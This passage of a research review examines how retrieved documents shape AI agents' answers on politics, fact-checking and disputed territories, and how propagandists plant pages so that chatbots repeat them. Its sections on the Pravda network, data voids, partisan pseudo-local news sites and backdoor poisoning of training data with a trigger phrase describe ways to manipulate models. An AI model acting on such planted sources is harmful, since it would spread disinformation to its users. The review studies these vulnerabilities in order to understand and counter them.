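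Usman also presented the 45 posts as a single file of retrieved documents, which is closer to what a web-grounded agent reads. Across seven open models, those most swayed by the feed were generally also the most swayed by the file. The link between models' results on the five-post test and on the file was weaker and could be due to chance.

Some runs included a warning before the file that an untrusted ranking system had picked the documents and might have overrepresented one viewpoint. The warning reduced the average contrast by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. The contrast for OLMo 3, the most easily swayed model, fell from 1.02 to 0.84, but the contrasts for the other models barely changed, and some rose slightly. *Sell Me This Stock*, on agents that recommend investments, reports a similar failure. With an added cross-check, a frontier model flagged tampered data in at least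 99% of turns, yet its recommendations were no more suitable for the client.

Balanced files, which gave both sides equal space, also shifted the models' decisions. The average shift was 0.12 to 0.48 from the decisions the models made with no documents.

The answers of OpenAI's Codex agents changed much less. Usman tested three versions, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. After 45 documents, none of their 18 contrasts was statistically significant when corrected for the number of tests. (With 18 tests, one or two may look significant by chance.) The largest contrast was 0.40, for Sol and Luna on performance reviews. Each case had only 20 pairs of runs, so the tests could have missed a real effect of that size.

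Sol's contrast on performance reviews was larger after five documents, at 0.70. Perhaps a long series of one-sided posts makes the slant easier to notice, but nobody has tested that explanation. It is also unclear whether the resistance comes from the models or from the Codex harness around them.

These results all come from one author's work on one subject. The posts were synthetic and written by one of the models tested, and no independent readers checked that the opposing posts were equally persuasive. Real articles about the minimum wage would differ in quality as well as in the position they take, and might have larger or smaller effects.

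### Checking political claims

Remote work has no agreed right answer, so these contrasts can't show whether the documents improved the decisions. Tests on fact-checking can show whether sources improve answers, at least if we accept the fact-checkers' verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

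Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of the six ratings or "Not enough information". Some models could write out intermediate reasoning and some could search the web. In the curated conditions, every model also received summaries retrieved from a database of more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles. The table shows how often models chose PolitiFact's rating, with six summaries in the curated conditions.

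| Model | No sources | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| o1, with reasoning | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not tested | 41% | not tested |

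Sources helped far more than reasoning did. Curated summaries raised the study's main score, which weights the six ratings equally, by an average of 233% across all the models.

The summaries behind that gain all included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the six 98% of the time, so the models only had to find the right summary and copy its rating. The result shows that the documents can almost completely determine the answer. It doesn't show whether models reach sound verdicts when they have good evidence, which could be tested by removing the verdicts from the summaries. Even with the verdicts, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right rating for only 41% of the claims.

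Web search probably benefited from the same shortcut, since GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers. It would presumably do worse on new claims that no fact-checker has examined yet, but DeVerna and colleagues did not test these. They found that when the database failed to return the matching summary, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of saying that they lacked information.

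Besides PolitiFact, the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often cited the fact-checkers FactCheck.org and Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and US government sites. Most of the rated sources had high reliability scores, and they tended to lean left even with PolitiFact excluded. But political lean was measured by who had shared each site on Twitter, so it describes the site's audience rather than the slant of its articles.

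Gemini 2.0 Flash gained nothing from search. It included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may not have found or used much relevant evidence. Systems labelled "web search" can evidently differ a great deal.

### A different search engine under the same agent

GPT-4o and Gemini use different models and different search systems, so comparing the two products can't show which matters more. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated the model from the search system by using a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents and 830 very difficult questions. Each question had a short answer, and annotators had checked that the collection contained the evidence for it.

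The same models searched this collection with two retrievers. BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and finds the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's, so it can match a document that uses different words. Switching from BM25 to the neural retriever raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% for GPT-5, from 14.6% to 35.4% for GPT-4.1, and from 15.5% to 36.1% for Claude Opus 4.

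When given all the supporting documents directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, answered 10.4% correctly with the neural retriever and 83.3% when given the documents. On these questions, the models failed mostly because they did not find the evidence, not because they misread it.

Finding the evidence also depends on the model, because the model writes the queries and decides when to stop. A better search engine can't help much if the agent rarely searches. With the neural retriever, GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question and found 79% of the supporting documents. GPT-4.1 searched about nine times and found 37%, and Qwen3-32B searched about once and found 8%.

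Chen and colleagues also made the collection almost 100 times larger by adding educational web pages. These pages, which were not meant to answer the questions, competed with the useful documents for the top five places in the results. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever. With BM25 it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, possibly because a larger collection gives the formula a better estimate of which words are rare and therefore informative.

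Neural retrievers don't always do better than BM25. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the agent SearchR1-32B scored 3.9% with BM25 and 10.4% with a neural retriever. *SAGE* (2026) tested the same agent on a different benchmark, where BM25 clearly beat the neural retrievers on questions with short answers.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) kept an agent, its instructions and its page reader fixed and changed only the commercial search provider, using Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl. The agent was about equally accurate with all three, although they supplied different evidence. If two pages give Claude Shannon's birth date, it hardly matters which one the agent reads. But two sets of pages on the minimum wage could support equally accurate answers with very different emphasis, which an accuracy score would not measure.

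On harder tests, the choice of search provider can also affect the score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every model the same Brave search tool because performance depends heavily on the tool. A capable model can partly make up for a poor search tool. In *SourceBench* (2026), when Tavily's results did not match the user's request, DeepSeek's reasoning model searched again with the missing requirements. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model did not correct the problem.

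People who switch between AI products also switch search systems. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but never appeared in Claude's. Two agents with equally good models could therefore disagree about whether a blender is worth buying because only one of them read what owners of that blender wrote on Reddit.

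### The same border in another language

Changing the language of the sources can change whose account the agent reads. Territorial disputes are a good test of this because the rival claimants often speak different languages. But the language of the question can shift an answer even without retrieval. Waight and colleagues found this for China, and *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it for international disputes. Experiments therefore have to vary the language of the documents separately from that of the question.

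In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) varied the sources given to models for 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in 49 languages. For example, they asked in English, Spanish and Arabic which country Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims, belongs to. Each model answered without documents, with ten Wikipedia passages in the question's language, or with ten from several relevant languages. In another version, the passages came only from languages other than the question's.

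The geopolitical bias score measures how much a model's answers in the language of the country that controls a territory differ from its answers in the languages of that country's rivals. A score of zero means the language made no difference. Passages in several languages reduced the score of Command-R, a model trained for retrieval, from 28.7 to 5.9, while passages in the question's language reduced it to only 12.2. For GPT-4o mini, passages in several languages reduced the score from 23.6 to 0.9.

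GPT-4o mini gave the same answer across languages 78.6% of the time without documents, but 71.7% of the time when it read passages only in the question's language. When the passages were only in other languages, the bias reversed, which is strong evidence that much of it followed the documents rather than the language of the question.

Without documents, GPT-4o mini favoured Russia's claim to Crimea. With Wikipedia passages, most of which favoured Ukraine, it consistently favoured Ukraine's claim. Even when a model was given a source, the question's language sometimes still affected the answer. Given the same neutral English passage on the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, GPT-4o concluded that the islands belonged to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in Chinese.

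Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, so answers might differ more with other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a collection of 118 million articles from state media. Answers differed most across languages when each question retrieved only state media from the country associated with its language, such as Russian state media for a question in Russian. The paper compares this to searching in a language in which one state's media dominate the available sources.

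English sources often have an advantage. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers, programs that re-sort search results before the model reads them, favour documents in English and in the language of the question. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models prefer to cite English documents even when others are more relevant. Jiang and colleagues observed that ChatGPT often searches only in English for questions in Chinese, so some speakers of other languages may get much the same sources as English speakers. That would make answers more consistent between countries, but the answers could leave out what only the local press reported.

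### When does a page override what the model learned?

New documents can change an answer only if the model follows them instead of what it learned in training. Earlier results seemed to conflict on how often this happens. In a 2021 experiment by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, models kept to their training about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. In a 2024 experiment by Jian Xie and colleagues, models followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time.

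Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the passages were written. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing passage but left the rest, which still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer, so nothing in them looked out of place.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment paired each of 450 simple questions, mostly about films and books, with a sentence that confidently stated a different answer. In one condition, the model received the question and the sentence together. In another, it answered first and then received the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, another version told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the sentence's answer.

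| Model | Sentence shown with the question | After the model had answered, obscure subjects | After the model had answered, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

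Models nearly always followed a sentence when nothing competed with it. Most followed it less often once they had committed to an answer, especially on subjects with popular Wikipedia articles, which probably came up more often in their training data. GPT-5.5 became more resistant only when its earlier answer was an actual turn in the conversation. When the user's message merely told it what it had said before, it still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. Such a reminder alone lowered the rates for DeepSeek and Llama to 80.2% and 70.0%.

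The instruction about which source to trust made the most difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the sentence every time. The opposite instruction had a much weaker effect on DeepSeek and Llama than on the other three.

The figures are high partly because the models often didn't know the correct answer. With no document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. But even on the best-known third of subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted the sentence 98.7% of the time when it came with the question. A model may also treat a lone statement in the user's message as something the user wants it to assume. But when an agent finds one false page among ten accurate ones, the number of pages that agree may affect its answer more than its training does.

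Instructions do not completely separate what a model reads in a document from what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did better when the document agreed with their training, even on tasks that required them to use only the document. Some researchers have tried to control how much a model relies on each source through its attention heads, small components that move information between words. They look for heads that favour either the document or memorised facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes in its review of this work that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the document and memorised facts changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

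These results suggest that an agent that searches before it answers may accept a page it would have questioned if it had first answered from its weights. A developer could instruct the agent to check every page against its own knowledge, and Jeripity Venkata suggests something similar for unverified sources. But if a government raised the minimum wage last month, an agent that trusted its outdated training would reject a page with the correct new rate.

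## Can sources be planted so that agents repeat them?

An agent usually accepts a page that nothing else contradicts, so someone could try to change its answers by publishing pages. Those pages could reach the agent through training or search.

Planted pages take longer to reach an agent through training than through search. Months can pass before a new model appears, filters may discard the pages, and any that remain make up a tiny part of the training data. But their influence would be hard to notice, because the model could repeat a claim without citing anything. A search can return a planted page as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and the page often then appears among the agent's citations. Search is therefore easier to study, and most of the evidence concerns it.

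Even so, a small number of documents can alter a model during training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Producing gibberish is a much simpler change than accepting a false account of a war.

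To work through search, a planted page has to meet two conditions, which Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues set out in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. The search engine must rank the page highly enough for the agent to see it, and the model must then use it in the answer:

P(page changes the answer) = P(search returns it) × P(it changes the answer | search returns it)

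A planted page can change more answers when few other pages cover the subject, because search returns it more often. Suppose the page changes the answer half the time when the agent finds it. If thousands of other pages cover the subject, search might return the planted one on 2% of runs, and it would change 1% of answers. With hardly any other pages on the subject, search might return it on 80% of runs, and it would change 40% of answers. A subject with few reliable pages, where poor ones dominate the search results, is called a data void.

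### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material from state media, officials and influencers, in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

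Few people read the network's sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably trying to reach large language models (LLMs) instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had thought of influencing AI, but not that this network's operators had. The low readership doesn't prove that they were targeting AI either, since a site that copies articles automatically costs little to run and may have few readers simply because it is poorly made.

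NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported the first attempt to measure the network's reach. The company, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts prompted each chatbot three times about each claim. They asked about the claim neutrally (the "innocent" prompt), asked about it as if it were true ("leading"), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

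Those percentages mean that 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false story on the network. Two of the ten chatbots do not cite sources, so they may have used the network's pages without showing it. Other false answers could have come from the state media that the network copies. Some of the links appeared in correct answers. For example, one chatbot said there was no definitive evidence that Donald Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece, yet listed three Pravda articles that said he had. So the 33.55% measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had spread, whether or not they got them from the network.

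In the clearest examples, chatbots seem to have found the planted articles through search rather than training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a false story that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on the article.

### Manipulation or a lack of better pages?

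In an academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked whether chatbots cite the network because it has manipulated them or because search finds little else. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three more were about claims that mainstream media had widely debunked, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details that only pro-Kremlin sources had reported, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

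| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious, in equal numbers | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The rates of false answers differ more than the rates of linking, which are fairly close. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of that difference. NewsGuard did not publish its results by type of prompt, so we don't know how the chatbots did on neutral questions. If, hypothetically, chatbots repeated a false claim after 10% of innocent prompts, 35% of leading ones and 55% of malign ones, their overall rate would be 33%, but neutral questions would get false answers only 10% of the time.

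Wording cannot fully explain the difference between the audits' results, though. Both audits included an identically worded question about whether Azov battalion fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues got only 21 false answers to all 13 of their questions combined. Even if all 21 concerned NewsGuard's claims, the rate for those claims would be 21 out of 160, or 13%.

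The choice of chatbots may have affected the results, and so may the delay of several weeks. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives timing as one reason later tests produce different results, because chatbots start to cite corrections as journalists publish them. If that is right, chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story soon after it appears, and a later audit will underestimate the early risk.

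The audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues looked for answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This criticism seems only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that calls the claim misinformation counts as a debunk.

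Alyukov and colleagues also object to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard defends these prompts on the grounds that some real users have false assumptions or want help spreading propaganda. Testing for that makes sense, but the combined rate is a poor guide to how chatbots answer honest questions.

### How strong is the case for data voids?

Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, 20 were to the questions about obscure details, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions, and none were to the three widely covered questions. Alyukov and colleagues therefore conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable pages are scarce.

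The comparison rests on only three questions, and nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Copilot. Gemini cited the network less but gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but about a third of the other answers with links presented Pravda's version as one of a set of conflicting reports, which gives a made-up story more credit than it deserves.

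The results also provide little evidence about whether planted sources influence models through training, because a link shows only what a search returned. Asking the same models the same questions with search off would have tested this better.

A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because inventing an event creates a data void about it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military denied having an F-16 instructor of that name, but several chatbots repeated the story. Honest reporters had no reason to write about the death of an instructor who didn't exist, so every page about it would have been false until someone debunked the story.

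Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin articles in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect a network trying to exploit data voids to concentrate on obscure stories.

The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, and the company's co-chief executive also blamed data voids for the problem (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). They disagree mainly about how much the network itself matters and how often ordinary users see its claims. Suppose one news question in 1,000 touches on a planted story and chatbots repeat the story in a third of those cases. Then one news answer in 3,000 repeats a planted story. Most users would never notice, but a service that handles millions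 of news questions a day would still repeat planted stories hundreds of times a day.

A follow-up audit in May 2025 suggests that the network's pages were often not needed for chatbots to repeat Russian disinformation. Sadeghi reports that some chatbots had stopped citing the pages but still repeated the disinformation, now citing other propaganda sites for it.

Removing the Pravda network from training data has similar limits. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports filtering the network's domains out of the corpus. But Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. A filter that blocks the original sites would leave those Wikipedia articles in the corpus.

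### Chatbots against search engines in 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots' failures with those of ordinary search. In July 2026, the US broadcaster and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each claim. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

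That is well above the 48% in NewsGuard's Pravda audit, but the newer test left out malign prompts and several of the less popular chatbots, so we can't tell how much of the difference is improvement. These rates also depend on how often chatbots decline to answer, since a refusal neither repeats a falsehood nor corrects it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that false answers in NewsGuard's wider audits of news claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year, after a period when most chatbots had declined many questions about news and politics.

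The chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex did. NPR graded the search engines leniently, since a page of results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the claim uncritically. But including Yandex may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans. The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge claims more often than the results themselves did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

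Google replied that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Some answers are hard to score. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers like this as debunks, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before reaching that caveat.

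An agent can sometimes find the rare accurate source in a data void. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that AI tools had found and summarised a conspiracy theory's only existing debunking, which was in Turkish. But the problem can be worse in smaller languages. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

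State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or few reliable outlets may have covered those claims, which would make searches return more state-aligned pages and also make the claims harder to debunk. The pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

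Planted pages can be domestic and true. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, political groups ran websites that resembled local newspapers but promoted one side. For example, the Juneau Independent, a real local outlet in Alaska, found that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator.

NewsGuard's analysts tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and published the results in Politico on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source that the text named.

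ChatGPT cited these sites in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 (29.2%), with the other five chatbots in between. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but with so few answers, the order of the other five could easily change in a repeat test. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, so the difference does not establish that the chatbots have a left-leaning bias.

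The 48.2% comes from prompts that the analysts built around partisan sites they already knew, so it doesn't measure how often election answers in general rely on such sites. The answers were not necessarily false. The problem is that a voter would see what looked like a local newspaper and not learn who was behind it. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

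NPR, which does not sell ratings, found much the same problem in a separate test of ChatGPT. When a reporter asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, the chatbot listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann (Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). It belonged to a network of ten sites, each promoting a Democrat in a competitive House race. About half of ChatGPT's responses in the test (19) cited at least one article from the network, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

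ChatGPT said that McCann had the most detailed published affordability plan, and that may have been true. But if nobody has published a detailed account of his opponents' plans, he will look better prepared whatever they intend to do. A congressional race with little local coverage is a data void too, and 16 articles could fill much of it.

### Why some products are more exposed

Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the sites that ChatGPT cited. The same web pages were available to both companies, so the difference must lie in how their systems find or use them.

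The study by Mochizuki and colleagues suggests that finding them matters more. The researchers collected 3,861 answers to questions about politics in the United States and Japan from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5, all with search on. They sorted the cited publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to get content published there. An official party website would be very hard, for instance, while almost anyone can post on an open blogging platform.

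The systems differed in how often they cited publishers that are easy to place content with. When a system cited few primary sources, its search results also tended to contain few, which suggests that the shortage comes more from the search stage than from the model's choice among the results. Answers about ruling parties relied more on publishers that are easy to place content with than answers about opposition parties did. Telling the system about the user's politics and political knowledge made little difference.

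Mochizuki and colleagues measured how exposed systems are to planted sources, not how often attacks succeed. A system that often cites open platforms may still reject false posts on them, and a system that cites only party websites will repeat whatever the parties publish.

### When AI writes the pages

Language models also make pages cheaper to produce. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since propagandists began using generative AI. This could create a loop in which one AI system writes a page, another finds it or learns from it, and its answer becomes material for more pages.

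Researchers have observed parts of this loop. In mid-2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian operation whose fake local newspapers included the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". The chatbots repeated the stories 31.75% of the time and failed to recognise the partly AI-powered sites as propaganda fronts. Sadeghi adds that the chatbots' technology probably helped create the stories, but this is a guess about which models the operation used.

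In the other direction, Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbot answers to support claims that had little other evidence. Neither observation shows a single claim completing the full loop, from an AI-written page to a chatbot's answer, then to a new page and another system's answer. The idea that such loops will make the web steadily less accurate is also only a prediction.

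Whether errors would build up depends on how many survive each round. In a very simple model:

errors after the next round = r × errors now + n

Here r is the share of existing errors that survive when AI systems rewrite the pages, and n is the share of claims that the rewriting makes false. Suppose, for illustration, that n is 5% and the web starts with no errors on some subject. If 60% of errors survive each round, the error rate rises to 5%, then 8%, then 9.8%, and levels off at 12.5%. If 90% survive, it levels off at 50%. A loop can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on how well the systems catch mistakes.

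Corrections can spread through the same loop. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims once the articles enter the training data. That would lower r in the formula.

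## What would a fair choice of sources be, and what moves agents towards it?

An agent can read only a few of the pages relevant to a question, so it has to favour some sources. Favouring the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a medical question helps the user, but favouring a claim because it appears twice does not. Whether a preference is a fault depends on what a good choice of sources should achieve. People reasonably want at least four things from the selection: reliability, balance between viewpoints, a wide range of voices, and respect for the user's own choice.

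### Four standards

Choosing sources for reliability means favouring those with a record of being right about the subject in question, since a newspaper can cover elections well and vaccine trials badly. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested barely took a news site's reliability into account, so they would do badly by this standard.

Balance means presenting the main positions on a disputed question fairly, but someone has to decide how much space each deserves. An agent could defensibly split the space evenly, follow public opinion or follow expert opinion. Suppose 70% of the public and 40% of economists support a particular rise in the minimum wage. Supporters would get half the space under an even split, 70% if the agent followed public opinion and 40% if it followed expert opinion.

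Breadth is about who is speaking, whichever side they take. Five articles for a higher minimum wage and five against would be balanced, but if American economists wrote all ten, the user would not hear from cleaners, café owners or anyone in another country.

The user's choice matters because people asking the same question may want different sources. One person may want only peer-reviewed research and another only the local press. By this standard, an agent should follow such a request and mention anything important that the restriction leaves out.

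*Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* proposes a simpler test, under which an agent is neutral if its sources are transparent and its information is accurate. The test doesn't require a definition of the political centre, but an agent could pass it by openly citing ten accurate articles that all argue for the same side.

Which standard should come first depends on the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) contrasts asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence should lead to a single figure for the tax rate, but to a truer picture of how the owners disagree, so an agent that reduced their opinions to one view would be wrong. Only one of the 36 major retrieval benchmarks surveyed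 in the paper tested whether a system could summarise opinions.

The minimum-wage question involves both facts and values. The effect of a minimum wage on jobs is an uncertain matter of fact, but evidence alone can't settle whether higher pay for many workers is worth some lost jobs.

A single score that combines all the standards is hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed for some other reason, but the combined figure doesn't show which.

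### When reliable sources lean to one side

Reliability and political balance conflicted in the fact-checking tests by DeVerna and colleagues. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly cited sites with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. The most cited site, PolitiFact, had a NewsGuard score of 100 out of 100 and a political score of −0.3, on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The pattern was the same with a different set of reliability ratings.

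The best argument that this is good judgement is that the models had to check facts, and they used fact-checkers, news agencies and government sites. If the most accurate sources on these claims have left-leaning audiences, balancing the citations would require less accurate sources and make the answers worse. An Associated Press report also contains the same facts regardless of who shares it.

The best argument for calling the preference bias is that accuracy covers only what an outlet prints, while editors also choose which stories to run and fact-checkers choose whose claims to check. An agent could therefore pick up one side's priorities from articles without errors. The reliability scores might also lean the same way if the raters and the outlets have similar ideas of good journalism. When Khan and colleagues swapped outlets' names, models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more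 often under the names of left-leaning outlets, so content can't explain the whole preference.

Part of the dispute could be settled by comparing what an agent cites with what it could have cited:

excess lean = left-leaning share of citations − left-leaning share of equally reliable, relevant pages

Suppose left-leaning outlets published 65% of the reliable pages on a set of claims. An agent that ignored politics would cite them about 65% of the time. If it cites them 85% of the time, reliability doesn't explain the other 20 points. DeVerna and colleagues recorded the sites that the models cited but not the pages the models passed over. Their study leaves open whether the lean comes from the model, the search system or the supply of accurate sources.

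Nothing in the formula tests the reliability ratings, so they need a separate test. Reviewers with different politics could check a random sample of articles for errors without seeing the outlets' names. If left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same score made the same number of errors, the ratings would be fair in that respect. Researchers could test for omissions by listing important facts that only one side's outlets reported and counting how many from each side appear in the agents' answers.

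Until someone does this, the argument that agents are using good judgement seems stronger when the question is whether a politician's claim is true, because a good fact-check is the most useful page an agent could find. The argument that they are biased is stronger for a question such as "What are the main issues in this election?", where answering is mostly a matter of choosing what to include.

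### Official sources and rating services can be wrong

Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government sources, which is often sensible. But after Argentina's government took control of the national statistics agency in 2007, the agency understated inflation for years, while private economists published more accurate figures. Honest institutions can also make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. An agent that always put official sources first would have repeated both false claims and rejected the more accurate sources that contradicted them.

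Rating services make their own judgements about which journalistic standards count, how much weight each one gets, and which sites to rate. Many readers, for example, would rate Wikipedia higher than Media Bias/Fact Check does. Agreement between services is only partly reassuring, because raters from the same profession can share blind spots.

### Changing the training mix

A developer can add text from under-represented groups, give that text more weight, or remove text such as scripted state news. This could work, since Waight and colleagues changed a small model's answers by adding a few thousand articles. But extra weight can't replace missing text. In the earlier invented example, two filters left only 4 of group B's 100 documents. Repeating each of the four about six times would bring B's share back to 10%, but the other 96 would still be missing.

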